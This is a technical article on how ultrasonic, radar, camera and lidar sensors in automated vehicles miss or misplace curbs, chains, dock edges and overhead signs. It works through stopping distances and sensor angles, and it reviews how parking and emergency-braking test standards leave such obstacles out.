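# Low and High Obstacles in Automated Driving: What Ultrasonic Sensors, Radar, Cameras and Lidar Miss, and How Sensor Fusion Covers the Gaps

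## What the sensors measure and which obstacles they miss

A car that parks, brakes or steers by itself relies on an estimate of what is around it. The estimate comes from four kinds of sensor: ultrasonic sensors, which use sound; radar, which uses radio waves; lidar, which uses laser light; and cameras. Software turns their output into a list of obstacles or a map of free and occupied space. Another car straight ahead is fairly easy to detect because it is large and mostly metal, and it fills the space from just above the road to well above the bumper.

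Many obstacles are low, thin or raised off the ground. A curb is a low step at the edge of the road, and a short bollard can stand lower than the hood. A chain across a driveway is thin, with open space above and below it, as is a gate arm, which sits somewhat higher. A projecting loading dock or the bed of a parked trailer has a hard edge at about the height of a car's hood or windshield, but a sensor in the bumper points at the empty space underneath. A car can pass under an overhead sign and over a steel plate on the road, but both can produce a strong radar echo, and a car that brakes hard for them may be hit from behind.

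### Angles, fields of view and errors

Two angles give the direction from a sensor to an object. Azimuth is the horizontal angle, to the left or right of straight ahead. Elevation is the vertical angle, above or below the horizontal. Software has to calculate the object's height above the road from its elevation and distance, the sensor's height and the tilt of the car at that moment.

A sensor's field of view is the range of horizontal and vertical angles within which it can detect objects. It looks like a fan from above and a wedge from the side. This sketch shows the side view for a car with one sensor (S) in its front bumper and a short bollard (b) just ahead.

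```

[sign]

. '

. '
         _______                      . '
     ___/   |   \____         . '          field of view
    |                S - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  elevation 0
    '--(o)------(o)--'    ' .
                                  ' .
   _____________________[b]_______________' .____[curb]_____
```

The curb is inside the sensor's field of view, but the bollard is below its lower edge. If no other sensor covers that spot, the bollard is in a blind zone, which is a space near the vehicle, at a given height, that no working sensor covers. As the car moves forward, the curb also passes below the lower edge, so a sensor can detect a curb at several meters and lose it just before the wheel reaches it. The sign passes out of the top of the field of view as the car approaches. At 150 meters, a sign 5 meters above the road is still in view, but it is less than two degrees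 above a bumper radar's straight-ahead line, so it is in nearly the same direction as a stopped car underneath it. Hard braking tips the field of view downward. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), a review from RWTH Aachen University, lists this pitching, along with dips and slopes in the road, among the reasons that radar loses a target.

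A sensor can miss an object inside its field of view if it cannot separate the object from its neighbors. Angular resolution is the smallest angle between two objects at which a sensor can tell them apart. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates angular resolution as very high for lidar, high for cameras, low for radar and very low for ultrasonic sensors. With coarse resolution, a sign and the car stopped below it can merge into a single echo.

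A missed detection is a failure to report a real obstacle, while a false alarm is a report of an obstacle when nothing blocks the path. Research papers usually call these false negatives and false positives. In the sketch, the system would miss a detection if it did not report the bollard. It would raise a false alarm if it placed the sign on the road, and the resulting stop would be phantom braking.

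### What each sensor measures, and what software infers

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a short pulse of sound too high for people to hear and calculates distance from the time the echo takes to return. The strength of the echo depends on the material, shape and size of the object that reflected it, according to *Evaluation of the Performance of Available Backover Prevention Technologies for Light Vehicles*, a 2007 report by Mazzae and Garrott for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A typical car sensor has a single vibrating membrane, and its raw output is one voltage that rises and falls as echoes arrive but doesn't show the angle they came from. A curb and a wall one meter away return echoes after the same delay, so software has to infer height from finer differences in the signal. In *Capsule Neural Network based Height Classification using Low-Cost Automotive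 Ultrasonic Sensors* (2019), Pöpperl, Gulagundi and colleagues trained a neural network at the supplier Valeo to do this. It sorts objects into four height classes, divided at 10, 30 and 50 centimeters. A car can drive over objects in the lowest class and can slowly cross those between 10 and 30 centimeters if it has the clearance. Crossing anything taller would damage the car, and objects above 50 centimeters also stop a door from opening.

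Radar transmits radio waves and receives their reflections. Most automotive radars sweep the wave's frequency upward and compare the echo with the outgoing signal, which yields the object's distance and, through the Doppler shift, the speed at which it is approaching or receding. A row of antennas adds the azimuth. A conventional radar has only a horizontal row, so it has no elevation resolution (*RadarXFormer*, 2026). Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, adds antennas in the vertical direction. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the four dimensions as distance, azimuth, elevation and speed along the line of sight, and cautions that the antenna's size and calibration limit the accuracy of the elevation measurement. Sideways motion does not appear in the Doppler shift, so software must infer it from successive measurements. Software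 must also infer height when the radar is conventional. Laribi, Hahn and colleagues, at Daimler and Ulm University, did so from the Doppler shift of a stationary object as the car drew closer.

Cameras emit nothing and record the light that arrives from each direction, which gives them azimuth and elevation in fine detail, along with color, but no distance. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls recovering distance from one image inherently ill-posed, because scenes of different sizes can produce the same picture. For example, a short bollard nearby and a tall one farther away can look alike. Neural networks estimate distance using cues learned from many images, such as perspective and the way one object hides another. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) used altered images to show that a network called MonoDepth estimated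 distance mainly from where an object stood in the picture. Changing the object's apparent size while its point of contact with the ground stayed fixed did not change the estimate. Newer networks train on far more data and may well behave differently, but this cue is of little use for a chain or a gate arm, which has no ground contact along most of its length. A second camera, or a second image taken after the car has moved, lets software calculate distance by geometry instead.

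Lidar sends out pulses of laser light, usually infrared, and times their return. Since the direction of each beam is known, every return gives a point with a distance, azimuth, elevation and brightness. Lidar therefore measures height more directly than the other three sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *How our cars drive* that its lidar reaches up to 300 meters in all directions. Common lidars do not measure speed directly. Software must also decide which points belong to the road surface and which to objects on it, and this is difficult for curbs. *CurbNet* (2024) describes curbs as long, narrow lines that make up a small part of the lidar points, and notes that cameras struggle as well because a curb is often nearly the same color as the road.

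### Three ways detection fails

An obstacle may return no usable signal because it is outside the sensor's field of view or reflects too little energy back. A chain has very little surface to reflect sound, and an ultrasonic pulse from a bumper can pass under a loading dock. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Parking assistance* lists both hazards. Some shapes and materials are, in Mazzae and Garrott's phrase, "virtually invisible to radar". Lidar has trouble with dark surfaces. *SurfFill* (2025), a paper on laser scanning in general, reports that the scanner misses a point completely when its return is too weak to distinguish from background noise. For a camera, the nearest equivalent is a lack of light or contrast. Better processing cannot recover an obstacle that left no trace in the current measurement, so the system needs a different sensor, a different mounting position, or a stored detection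 from a moment earlier.

Sometimes the echo arrives, but the system puts its source at the wrong height or position. The standard example is a radar that places an overhead sign on the road surface. Radio waves can also bounce off a guard rail or a tunnel wall on their way back, and the radar then reports an object where there is none. A flat trailer can cause a more dangerous error. Scholtes and Eckstein describe how the point of reflection can jump from the rear of such a vehicle to the driver's cab. The measured distance is then too long by roughly the length of the bed, so the car may drive into the truck even though the radar has detected it.

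Lidar also makes position errors. Its beam is a narrow cone, so part of it can strike a chain while the rest continues to the wall behind. The reported distance can then vary from one measurement to the next, as *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) documents with two rotating lidars. Mirrors and windows can also create points where nothing exists.

Radar has a reputation for not detecting stopped vehicles, largely because software discards correct detections. Scholtes and Eckstein state that radar detects stationary objects well. The software often ignores these objects, especially if they have not moved since they came into view, because otherwise the car would brake for bridges and signs. This filtering can also remove a stopped truck.

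Some of this filtering happens early in the radar's own processing. Radar processors generally keep only peaks above a threshold set from the surrounding noise, and as Wu and colleagues point out, later software never receives the weaker ones. *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian who returns one weak echo while the ground returns several strong ones. Lowering the threshold enough to keep the pedestrian also lets in more of the ground, while raising it removes both. A pedestrian may reflect a thousandth as much radar energy as a truck alongside, or less.

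Removing the road surface from lidar data involves the same compromise. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, fitted large dump trucks with lidar and ran a standard ground filter on rough terrain. One set of thresholds marked uneven ground as obstacles, and another marked small rocks as ground. Paved roads are smoother, but a curb or a low bollard is also close to the threshold between ground and obstacle. When a single pulse produced several echoes, keeping the last one worked better in dust because it preserved the surfaces behind the cloud. By the same logic, that setting could discard the echo from a chain and keep the one from the wall behind it.

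When a car misses an obstacle, the designer needs the raw sensor data as well as the final list of objects, because the obstacle is absent from the list whether the echo never came back or the software filtered it out. These two failures need very different fixes. Restoring filtered echoes is cheaper because it requires no new hardware, but it also brings back the false alarms that the filter was suppressing.

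### Why the level of automation matters

The harm from a missed detection depends on whether a human is also watching the road. Human and system roles are usually described with the six levels, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the vehicle drives without human supervision or takeover, within stated limits of place, weather and speed. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride."

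The automation level describes the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, whatever people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, and SAE International notes that one vehicle can have features at several levels. The same bumper sensors, with the same blind zone, could therefore serve a supervised parking aid and an unsupervised one at different times.

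Suppose a chain hangs in that blind zone. At Level 2, the car hits it only if both the sensors and the driver fail. Drivers may not look, notice the chain or brake in time, but they are a second detector that works on different principles from the sensors. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the car, so the sensors missing the chain is enough to cause a collision. Waymo's driverless cars have hit both chains and gates.

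False alarms are also a bigger problem without a driver. A driver can see that the road is clear and press the accelerator, but an unsupervised car has to decide by itself whether it can proceed. Brühl and colleagues warn that too many false alarms in a crowded place could leave it unable to move. The designer of a Level 4 vehicle therefore cannot make every sensor more sensitive and accept the extra stops. The system has to detect low chains and high dock edges but keep driving under signs and over steel plates.

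## Deciding which heights must be seen, and from how far

A useful sensing requirement pairs each obstacle with the distance at which the vehicle must detect it. The designer first lists everything the vehicle could meet where it will operate, with the height of each object's top and, if the object doesn't reach the ground, the height of its underside. The designer then decides which of these the vehicle can drive over or under, and at what speed. For the rest, the designer calculates how far away the vehicle must detect each one to stop in time, and at what angle it appears from that distance. A design is more likely to go wrong in the list than in this easy calculation, because an obstacle left off the list will probably be missing from the tests too.

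### Over, under or stop

The four height classes that Pöpperl and colleagues used for their ultrasonic classifier also work for a whole vehicle. They depend only on the height of an object's top, so objects with open space underneath need a separate row.

| Height | Examples | At parking speed | At road speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | Steel plate, low curb, brick | Drive over | Drive over if flat, otherwise avoid |
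| 10 to 30 cm | Most curbs, wheel stops, lost cargo | Cross slowly if the vehicle has the clearance | Stop or steer around |
| 30 to 50 cm | Very short bollard, large rock | Stop | Stop or steer around |
| Over 50 cm | Wall, person, parked car | Stop, and leave room for the doors | Stop or steer around |
| Overhanging | Chain, gate arm, dock edge, sign, bridge | Stop unless the underside clears the roof | Stop unless the underside clears the roof |

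The 10-centimeter limit comes from parking and is too high for faster driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union, has a better criterion. It treats an object as passable if the vehicle can roll over it without unreasonable risk to the occupants or other road users. A brick 6 centimeters high is passable at 5 km/h but probably not at 110 km/h, while a flat steel plate is passable at both speeds. The worked example below uses an object 15 centimeters high, which a car at 50 km/h has to stop for or go around.

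The designer compares the underside of an overhanging object with the vehicle's full height, including any roof sensors, plus a margin for suspension movement and measurement error. If the vehicle is 1.8 meters tall and the margin is 20 centimeters, anything with an underside below 2 meters blocks the path. A road sign 5 meters up clears that limit even if the height estimate is off by a meter or two. A parking garage beam at 2.1 meters clears it by only 10 centimeters, so a vehicle that parks itself needs much better height measurements than one that only drives on highways.

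### The stopping distance

The vehicle must detect an obstacle before the distance to it shrinks to the stopping distance:

```
d = v·t + v² / (2a)
```

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 6.9 meters during the delay and 16.1 meters while braking, or 23 meters in all. The table gives the total stopping distance for three speeds, along with the angles from a sensor mounted 0.5 meters high in the front bumper.

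| Speed | Stopping distance | Angle that a 15 cm object spans | Elevation of a dock edge 1.2 m up | Elevation of a sign 5 m up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.85 m | 8° | 39° | 79° |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 0.37° | 1.7° | 11° |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 0.09° | 0.4° | 2.8° |

At 5 km/h the main difficulty is coverage. The 15-centimeter object spans a large angle, but its base is 30° below the horizontal, and the dock edge is 39° above the horizontal. A sensor that covers only 10° above and below the horizontal would miss both, however fine its resolution.

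At 110 km/h, everything from the road surface to the sign fits within about 3°, so a narrow field of view is enough and the limit is resolution. At 93 meters, a sensor with an elevation resolution of 1° would merge objects within 1.6 meters of each other in height. A sensor would need a vertical spacing of about 0.03° to get three rows of measurements on the 15-centimeter object.

The half-second delay has to cover capturing the data, detecting the object, confirming it is real and building up brake pressure. The European Commission uses shorter times for a vehicle or cyclist cutting in: 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking of 6 m/s². With these times, the car stops in 19.5 meters from 50 km/h. But the requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the system time to detect it. Debris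 that has only just come within range doesn't allow that time, so a designer shouldn't use the 0.1-second figure for it.

Braking at 6 m/s² also requires good grip and passengers who can tolerate it. If a slippery road halves the deceleration, the distance needed to stop from 110 km/h grows from 93 to 171 meters. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the Commission assumes only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. At that rate, a shuttle bus traveling at 50 km/h needs 47 meters, twice the distance in the table. All of these distances leave no space between the bumper and the obstacle, so a real requirement must add a margin. If the sensor is on the roof, it must also add the distance from the sensor to the bumper.

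The required detection range starts at zero distance. A driverless car that has been parked for an hour can't rely on what its sensors recorded as it pulled in, because someone may have left a box against its bumper since. Before it moves off, it has to check the space right next to its body, down to the ground.

### Slopes, crests and pitch

A steady slope doesn't change the angles, because the car and the road tilt together, but it does change the stopping distance. On a 5% downgrade, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 93 meters to 100.

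A change of slope ahead is harder to handle. Suppose the road is level for 43 meters and then climbs at 5%. At 93 meters its surface is 2.5 meters higher than the road under the car, and the base of an object lying there appears 1.2° above the horizontal. If the road instead falls at 5% from the same point, a sign 5 meters above the surface at 93 meters is also 2.5 meters higher than the road under the car, and it appears at the same 1.2°. The car must brake for the object and ignore the sign. Finer angular resolution can't distinguish them because their distance and elevation are identical, so the system needs the shape of the road, either from a map or by measuring the surface.

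A crest can also hide a low object completely. On a rounded crest with radius *R*, a sensor at height *h₁* can just see the top of an object of height *h₂* at this distance:

```
d = √(2R) · (√h₁ + √h₂)
```

On a crest with a radius of 2,000 meters, the bumper sensor first sees the top of the 15-centimeter object at 69 meters. That is too late at 110 km/h, so the car would have to slow to about 93 km/h. A sensor 2 meters up on the roof sees the same object at 114 meters. Both distances are best cases, since a sensor usually needs more than the top edge in view to detect an object.

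Vehicle pitch causes a height error that grows with distance. If braking tips the nose down by 1° and the software doesn't correct for it, everything at 93 meters appears 1.6 meters too high, so bare road seems about as high as a car's roof. At 23 meters the error is 40 centimeters, enough to move a flat steel plate into the 30-to-50-centimeter class. A heavy load in the trunk has the opposite effect and can place a real obstacle below the road, where the software may discard it as ground. To keep the height error within 10 centimeters, the pitch estimate must be accurate to within 0.25° at 23 meters and 0.06° at 93 meters. At parking distances, the same 1° shifts an object by less than 2 centimeters, which hardly matters.

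### Tests for parking and reversing

ISO 17386, the international standard for low-speed parking aids, uses an upright plastic pole 75 millimeters thick and 1 meter tall as its test object. UN Regulation 158 covers what a driver can see or detect behind a reversing vehicle, and its field-of-view test uses a cylinder 80 centimeters tall and 30 centimeters across. NHTSA has proposed rating cars on whether they brake automatically for pedestrians while reversing, with comments due by July 27, 2026.

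All of these test objects stand on the ground and reach well above 50 centimeters. The ISO pole is thin, so it is useful for finding gaps between neighboring sensors. But it crosses the beam of a bumper sensor at almost any mounting height, so a car that detects it perfectly can still miss a curb below the beam or a dock edge above it.

### Tests for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on what the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as motorway-type roads. Cars rarely encounter driveway chains or loading docks there, but they do encounter lost cargo. The regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h. In 2020, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022), and the member countries later agreed. With the braking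 figures above, that change lengthens the stopping distance from 31 to 127 meters, which reduces the apparent size of a 15-centimeter object at that distance from 0.27° to 0.07°.

The European Union's regulation has the most relevant track tests for low obstacles. Its original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, applies to driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated valet parking. In one test, the vehicle has to avoid one or more objects that it can't pass over, such as a trash can, a fallen bicycle or a fallen traffic sign, at speeds up to its maximum. Another checks that it doesn't brake hard for an object in its lane that it can pass over. Designers should want both, because together they penalize missed detections and false alarms. The regulation doesn't specify the objects, which need only be relevant to the conditions for which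 the manufacturer designed the vehicle, although the approval authority can ask for more.

The newest UN rules have even fewer fixed tests. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on July 30, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries that have signed the underlying agreement, including the United States, are expected to start bringing into national law in whole or in part (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

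Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, quotes a general duty to detect and respond to objects relevant to the driving task, but gives no heights. According to the forum's March 2026 session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach can cover a far wider range of obstacles than a test track can. However, the manufacturer has to write the list of heights and distances, and an assessor has to notice if it omits an obstacle such as a chain.

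### The US standard for automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new light vehicles in the United States to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians ahead (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). Its definition of automatic emergency braking also mentions "objects," but the collision tests use only a dummy car and pedestrian mannequins.

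Two further tests check for false alarms, both with the car driving at 80 km/h. In one, it approaches a steel plate lying flat on the road, 2.4 by 3.7 meters and 25 millimeters thick. The car needs 52 meters to stop from that speed, and at that distance the plate's thickness spans less than 0.03°, so in practice the system has to recognize the plate by some means other than measuring its height. In the other test, the car drives between two parked cars 4.5 meters apart.

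In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's braking would produce. The car can therefore pass even if it brakes somewhat for the plate. One second of braking just below the limit would slow it by nearly 9 km/h, which a driver following closely would notice.

The driver-assistance tests don't cover bridges or overhead signs, because the standard forbids overhead structures on the test route. The test with a gap between parked cars checks whether the system can distinguish objects to either side from objects straight ahead, but no test checks this for objects overhead. The track must also be smooth and dry, with a constant slope of no more than 1%, which rules out the crests and dips that make height hardest to judge. These conditions make the results repeatable and are reasonable in a legal standard, but they make a passing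 result weak evidence that the system will avoid phantom braking under a bridge.

The standard's deadline may move. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and made limited corrections that November, which the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025, and as of April 2026 the case had been on hold for more than a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Most manufacturers still have to comply from September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying that date to September 1, 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two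 Years*, makes the delay sound final. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, so the limits on it could change too.

### Obstacles that the tests leave out

The test objects described above don't include curbs, short bollards, chains, gate arms, loading docks or trailer beds. The fallen traffic sign on the European list comes closest to a low obstacle, and nothing on that list hangs above the ground with open space beneath it. Overhead signs and bridges are also missing. The European test for passable objects covers only objects the vehicle can roll over. A test drive on public roads will probably go under a few signs or bridges, but it isn't a controlled test with a set limit on braking.

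A designer can fill much of this gap on a test track at modest cost. A basic set of tests would include a 15-centimeter block at each of the three speeds, a chain across the lane at 60 centimeters and a hard edge at 1.2 meters with nothing underneath. To check for false alarms, the car should drive over the steel plate and under a sign just beyond a crest. All of these runs are worth repeating with a full trunk, because the extra load changes the pitch of every sensor fixed to the body.

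## Ultrasonic sensors: covering the last few meters

Many cars rely on ultrasonic sensors for the last few meters of a parking maneuver, but low blocks, chains and raised edges with nothing underneath are difficult for these sensors to detect. The sensors are small round membranes in the bumpers, cheap enough that a car can carry many of them. *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* (2024) uses a car with twelve and combines their echoes with images from a rear camera. An ultrasonic sensor measures distance to within a centimeter or two, but its beam is too narrow to cover everything the car can hit.

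### From pulse to distance

The membrane works as both loudspeaker and microphone. A voltage makes it vibrate briefly at around 50 kHz, and a returning echo makes it vibrate again. Bosch Rexroth's *BODAS Ultra Sonic System* (2026), a manual for sensors on off-road machines such as excavators, gives the calculation:

```
d = c·t / 2        c = 331.5 + 0.6·T
```

Here *d* is the distance in meters, *t* the time in seconds between pulse and echo, *c* the speed of sound in meters per second, and *T* the air temperature in °C. At 20 °C, an echo from an object 1 meter away takes 5.8 milliseconds. The manual excludes use in cars, but Bosch sells the same generation of sensor for cars, so the same physics applies even where the settings differ.

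If the software assumes 20 °C and the air is at −20 °C, it overestimates every distance by 7.5%. An object 1 meter away then appears 7.5 centimeters farther away than it is, which raises the risk of a collision. Air warmer than the software assumes makes objects appear closer than they are. A thermometer on the car lets the software correct most of this error. With that correction, Bosch Rexroth gives an accuracy of 1.5 to 2 centimeters within a meter and about 2% beyond that.

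Very short distances are harder to measure because the membrane keeps ringing briefly after sending the pulse, and the sensor can't detect an echo until the ringing dies down. Bosch lists 15 centimeters as the minimum distance its car sensors can measure, and an echo from that distance arrives after only 0.9 milliseconds. The sensors can detect closer objects, down to 3 or 6 centimeters depending on the version, but can't measure how far away they are. The off-road system's minimum is typically 12 to 18 centimeters, but aging, temperature and installation can raise it to 26 centimeters if the system doesn't use electrical counter-pulses to damp the ringing.

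An object inside the minimum distance may produce no reading or a false one. False readings occur when the sound bounces back and forth between object and bumper before the sensor registers it, so a box 10 centimeters away appears at 20 or 30 centimeters. If the car has just driven up to the box, the software can reject that reading because the distance was shrinking steadily and then jumped. A driverless car that has just switched on has no earlier readings to compare, so its ultrasonic sensors alone can't rule out a box against its bumper.

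### Locating an object without its height

A single echo doesn't show which direction it came from, so software can misjudge the space ahead. If a sensor 0.5 meters above the road receives an echo from 1 meter away, the source could be a wall 1 meter ahead, the top of a 15-centimeter curb 0.94 meters ahead, or a dock edge 1.2 meters high and 0.71 meters ahead. Software that assumes the echo came from straight ahead would overestimate the space in front of the dock by 29 centimeters.

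Neighboring sensors can work out where the object is along the bumper by trilateration, which means finding the point that lies at the right distance from each of them. If sensor B is a distance *s* to the side of sensor A, and they measure distances *r_A* and *r_B* to the same post, its position relative to A is:

```
x = (r_A² − r_B² + s²) / (2s)        (sideways, toward B)
y = √(r_A² − x²)                     (away from the bumper)
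```

If the sensors are half a meter apart and measure distances of 1.00 and 1.10 meters, the post is 4 centimeters to the side of sensor A and almost exactly 1 meter away.

Small errors in distance become larger errors in position, an effect that *A deep learning approach for direction of arrival estimation* (2022) describes as dilution of precision. If a post is 2 meters from both sensors, and one measures a centimeter too much and the other a centimeter too little, the calculated position shifts sideways by 8 centimeters. Doubling the spacing between the sensors halves this error. But sensors that are too far apart leave gaps between them close to the bumper, where an object is in range of only one.

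Sensors can also receive each other's pulses. If *r_AB* is half the length of the path from A to the object and on to B, it differs between a post and a flat wall:

```
post:   r_AB = (r_A + r_B) / 2
wall:   r_AB = √(s²/4 + r_A·r_B)
```

When both direct distances are 1 meter and the sensors are half a meter apart, the indirect measurement is 1.00 meters for a post and 1.03 meters for a wall. At 2 meters, the difference shrinks to 1.6 centimeters, which is less than the 2% measurement error. The software may therefore be unable to tell a post from a wall until the car is fairly close.

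These measurements don't reveal the object's height. The sensors sit in a horizontal row, so the distance *y* could run upward, downward or straight ahead, no matter how many sensors the row has. Sensors at different heights could in principle supply the missing angle, but Bosch Rexroth advises against mounting neighboring sensors at very different heights because its software treats everything as lying in one plane and would calculate the wrong position.

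### Where a curb and a dock edge leave the beam

The sensor's vertical angle determines how close an obstacle can come before it drops out of the beam. AUMOVIO's *Ultrasonic Sensor Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a car sensor's opening angles as 120° horizontally and 60° vertically, so the beam extends 30° above and below its center line. Bosch (2024) gives 35° for an off-road version, measured where the signal has dropped by 3 decibels, or half its power. For a level sensor at height *h_s* and an object's edge at height *h_o*, the edge leaves the beam at this horizontal distance:

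```
d = |h_s − h_o| / tan(half-angle)
```

| Sensor height and direction | Half-angle | Top of a 15 cm curb leaves at | Dock edge 1.2 m up leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, level | 30° | 0.61 m | 1.21 m |
| 0.5 m, level | 35° | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.5 m, tilted up 5° | 30° | 0.75 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.7 m, level | 30° | 0.95 m | 0.87 m |

Tilting the sensor up or mounting it higher keeps the dock edge in view longer but loses the curb sooner. A wider beam helps with both, though it also picks up more of the road.

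At 5 km/h, the car needs 0.85 meters to stop. With the level sensor in the first row, the dock edge leaves the beam 36 centimeters before the car gets that close, so the car has to brake for something it can no longer detect. The curb is still in the beam at 0.85 meters, but the car travels 0.69 meters during the half-second delay before the brakes act, and the curb drops out of the beam during that delay, at 0.61 meters. If the software cancels the braking command because the echo has stopped, the car hits the curb too.

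A real beam fades gradually at its edges, and according to Bosch Rexroth, the field of view widens to almost 180° within about 50 centimeters of the sensor. A curb may therefore reappear when the bumper is about 30 centimeters from it, since its top edge is then 46 centimeters from the sensor. The wider field doesn't help detect the dock edge, which is 0.7 meters above the sensor and so never comes within that range. Even if the edge returned an echo from directly above the bumper, the sensor would measure 70 centimeters, and the software could treat that as free space just before the edge reached the hood.

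### Remembering an obstacle after its echo stops

The software has to keep an obstacle in memory after its echo disappears. When an echo stops suddenly, one output of Bosch Rexroth's system holds the last distance for about 2 seconds by default, and the machine's manufacturer can set this time anywhere from zero to roughly 3 seconds.

A timer works well for an echo that flickers, but less well for a curb under the beam. A car creeping forward at 1 km/h takes 2.2 seconds to cover the last 0.6 meters, so the default would expire just before contact. A car that pauses for another vehicle and then continues would no longer have any record of the curb. During the hold, the reported distance also stays fixed while the real distance shrinks.

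A better approach is to store the obstacle's position on a map and use wheel rotation to track how far the car has moved toward it. The obstacle then stays on the map as long as the car remains near it, even if the car stops for ten minutes.

This works for curbs and docks because they don't move. A child detected at 1 meter may walk away or sit down below the beam, and the sensor gets no echo in either case. The car may never move if the software keeps the child on the map forever, but deleting the child after a few seconds may let the car drive into a child sitting by the bumper. At Level 4 there is no driver to look, so a different sensor has to check that spot before the software clears it.

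### Weak echoes and echoes from the road

Some objects return too little sound even in the middle of the beam. At 50 kHz the wavelength is about 7 millimeters, and a smooth surface much larger than that reflects sound roughly as a mirror reflects light. A flat panel therefore returns a strong echo when it faces the bumper but sends most of the sound away from the sensor when it is angled. Chains and ropes are too thin to return much sound, and soft materials such as powder snow absorb much of it.

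Making the sensor more sensitive can help, but it also strengthens the echoes it picks up from the road. If the sensor is mounted half a meter above the road and its beam has a 30° half-angle, the lower edge of the beam reaches the road 1 meter away, measured along the beam. From that distance outward, echoes from the road arrive at the same time as echoes from obstacles. Gravel produces many road echoes and smooth ground produces few, but Bosch Rexroth warns that on smooth ground the sensor is so sensitive that it can detect cracks.

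As in radar, a threshold that follows the surrounding noise limits these false alarms. Rough ground raises the threshold, so the sensor ignores echoes from gravel but also misses other weak echoes from the same distance. Mounting height also affects the threshold. When Bosch Rexroth tested a sensor with a plastic pole 75 millimeters thick, the detection area within the first 2 meters was narrower at a mounting height of 50 centimeters than at 150, because the lower sensor received more ground echoes and its threshold rose.

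The software can also wait for several matching echoes before it accepts an object. This removes random noise but delays detection. If a sensor measures every 120 milliseconds, a car at 5 km/h travels 17 centimeters for each extra echo the software waits for.

Pulse length is another compromise. Bosch Rexroth's longer pulses resist outside noise better, but they can hide a small object in front of a large one because the two echoes overlap. For example, a garage door can hide a chain hung just in front of it. A designer who tests only with a chain in an open parking lot won't find this problem. The company's default setting separates such objects better within 2 meters but updates more slowly farther out.

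### Early tests of backing sensors

The most detailed public tests of these systems are about twenty years old. NHTSA's *Vehicle Backover Avoidance Technology Study* (2006), a report to the US Congress, covered eight sensor-based warning systems for reversing. Five used ultrasonic sensors, two used radar and one combined the two. Four of the systems were factory-fitted, and the rest were aftermarket products.

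Mazzae and Garrott parked each vehicle on a floor marked in one-foot squares, put it in reverse with the engine off, and recorded where each object set off a warning. The objects included traffic cones from 30 to 91 centimeters tall, plastic poles, a low parking curb and two child-sized crash dummies. An adult and children aged one and three also took part. In the moving tests, falling weights pulled a suspended pole or dummy behind the vehicle at 3 to 6 km/h, and the children walked, ran or rode toys.

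All eight systems could generally detect a moving adult, but they did poorly with children. The systems' maximum range for detecting a three-year-old varied from 1.2 to 3.4 meters, and most detection areas had holes where a standing child set off no warning. The system on a Lincoln Navigator missed a one-year-old who crawled behind the vehicle. It detected the same child walking back, but only after the child had crossed most of the vehicle's width. Another system detected a walking one-year-old but lost her when she bent down to pick something up.

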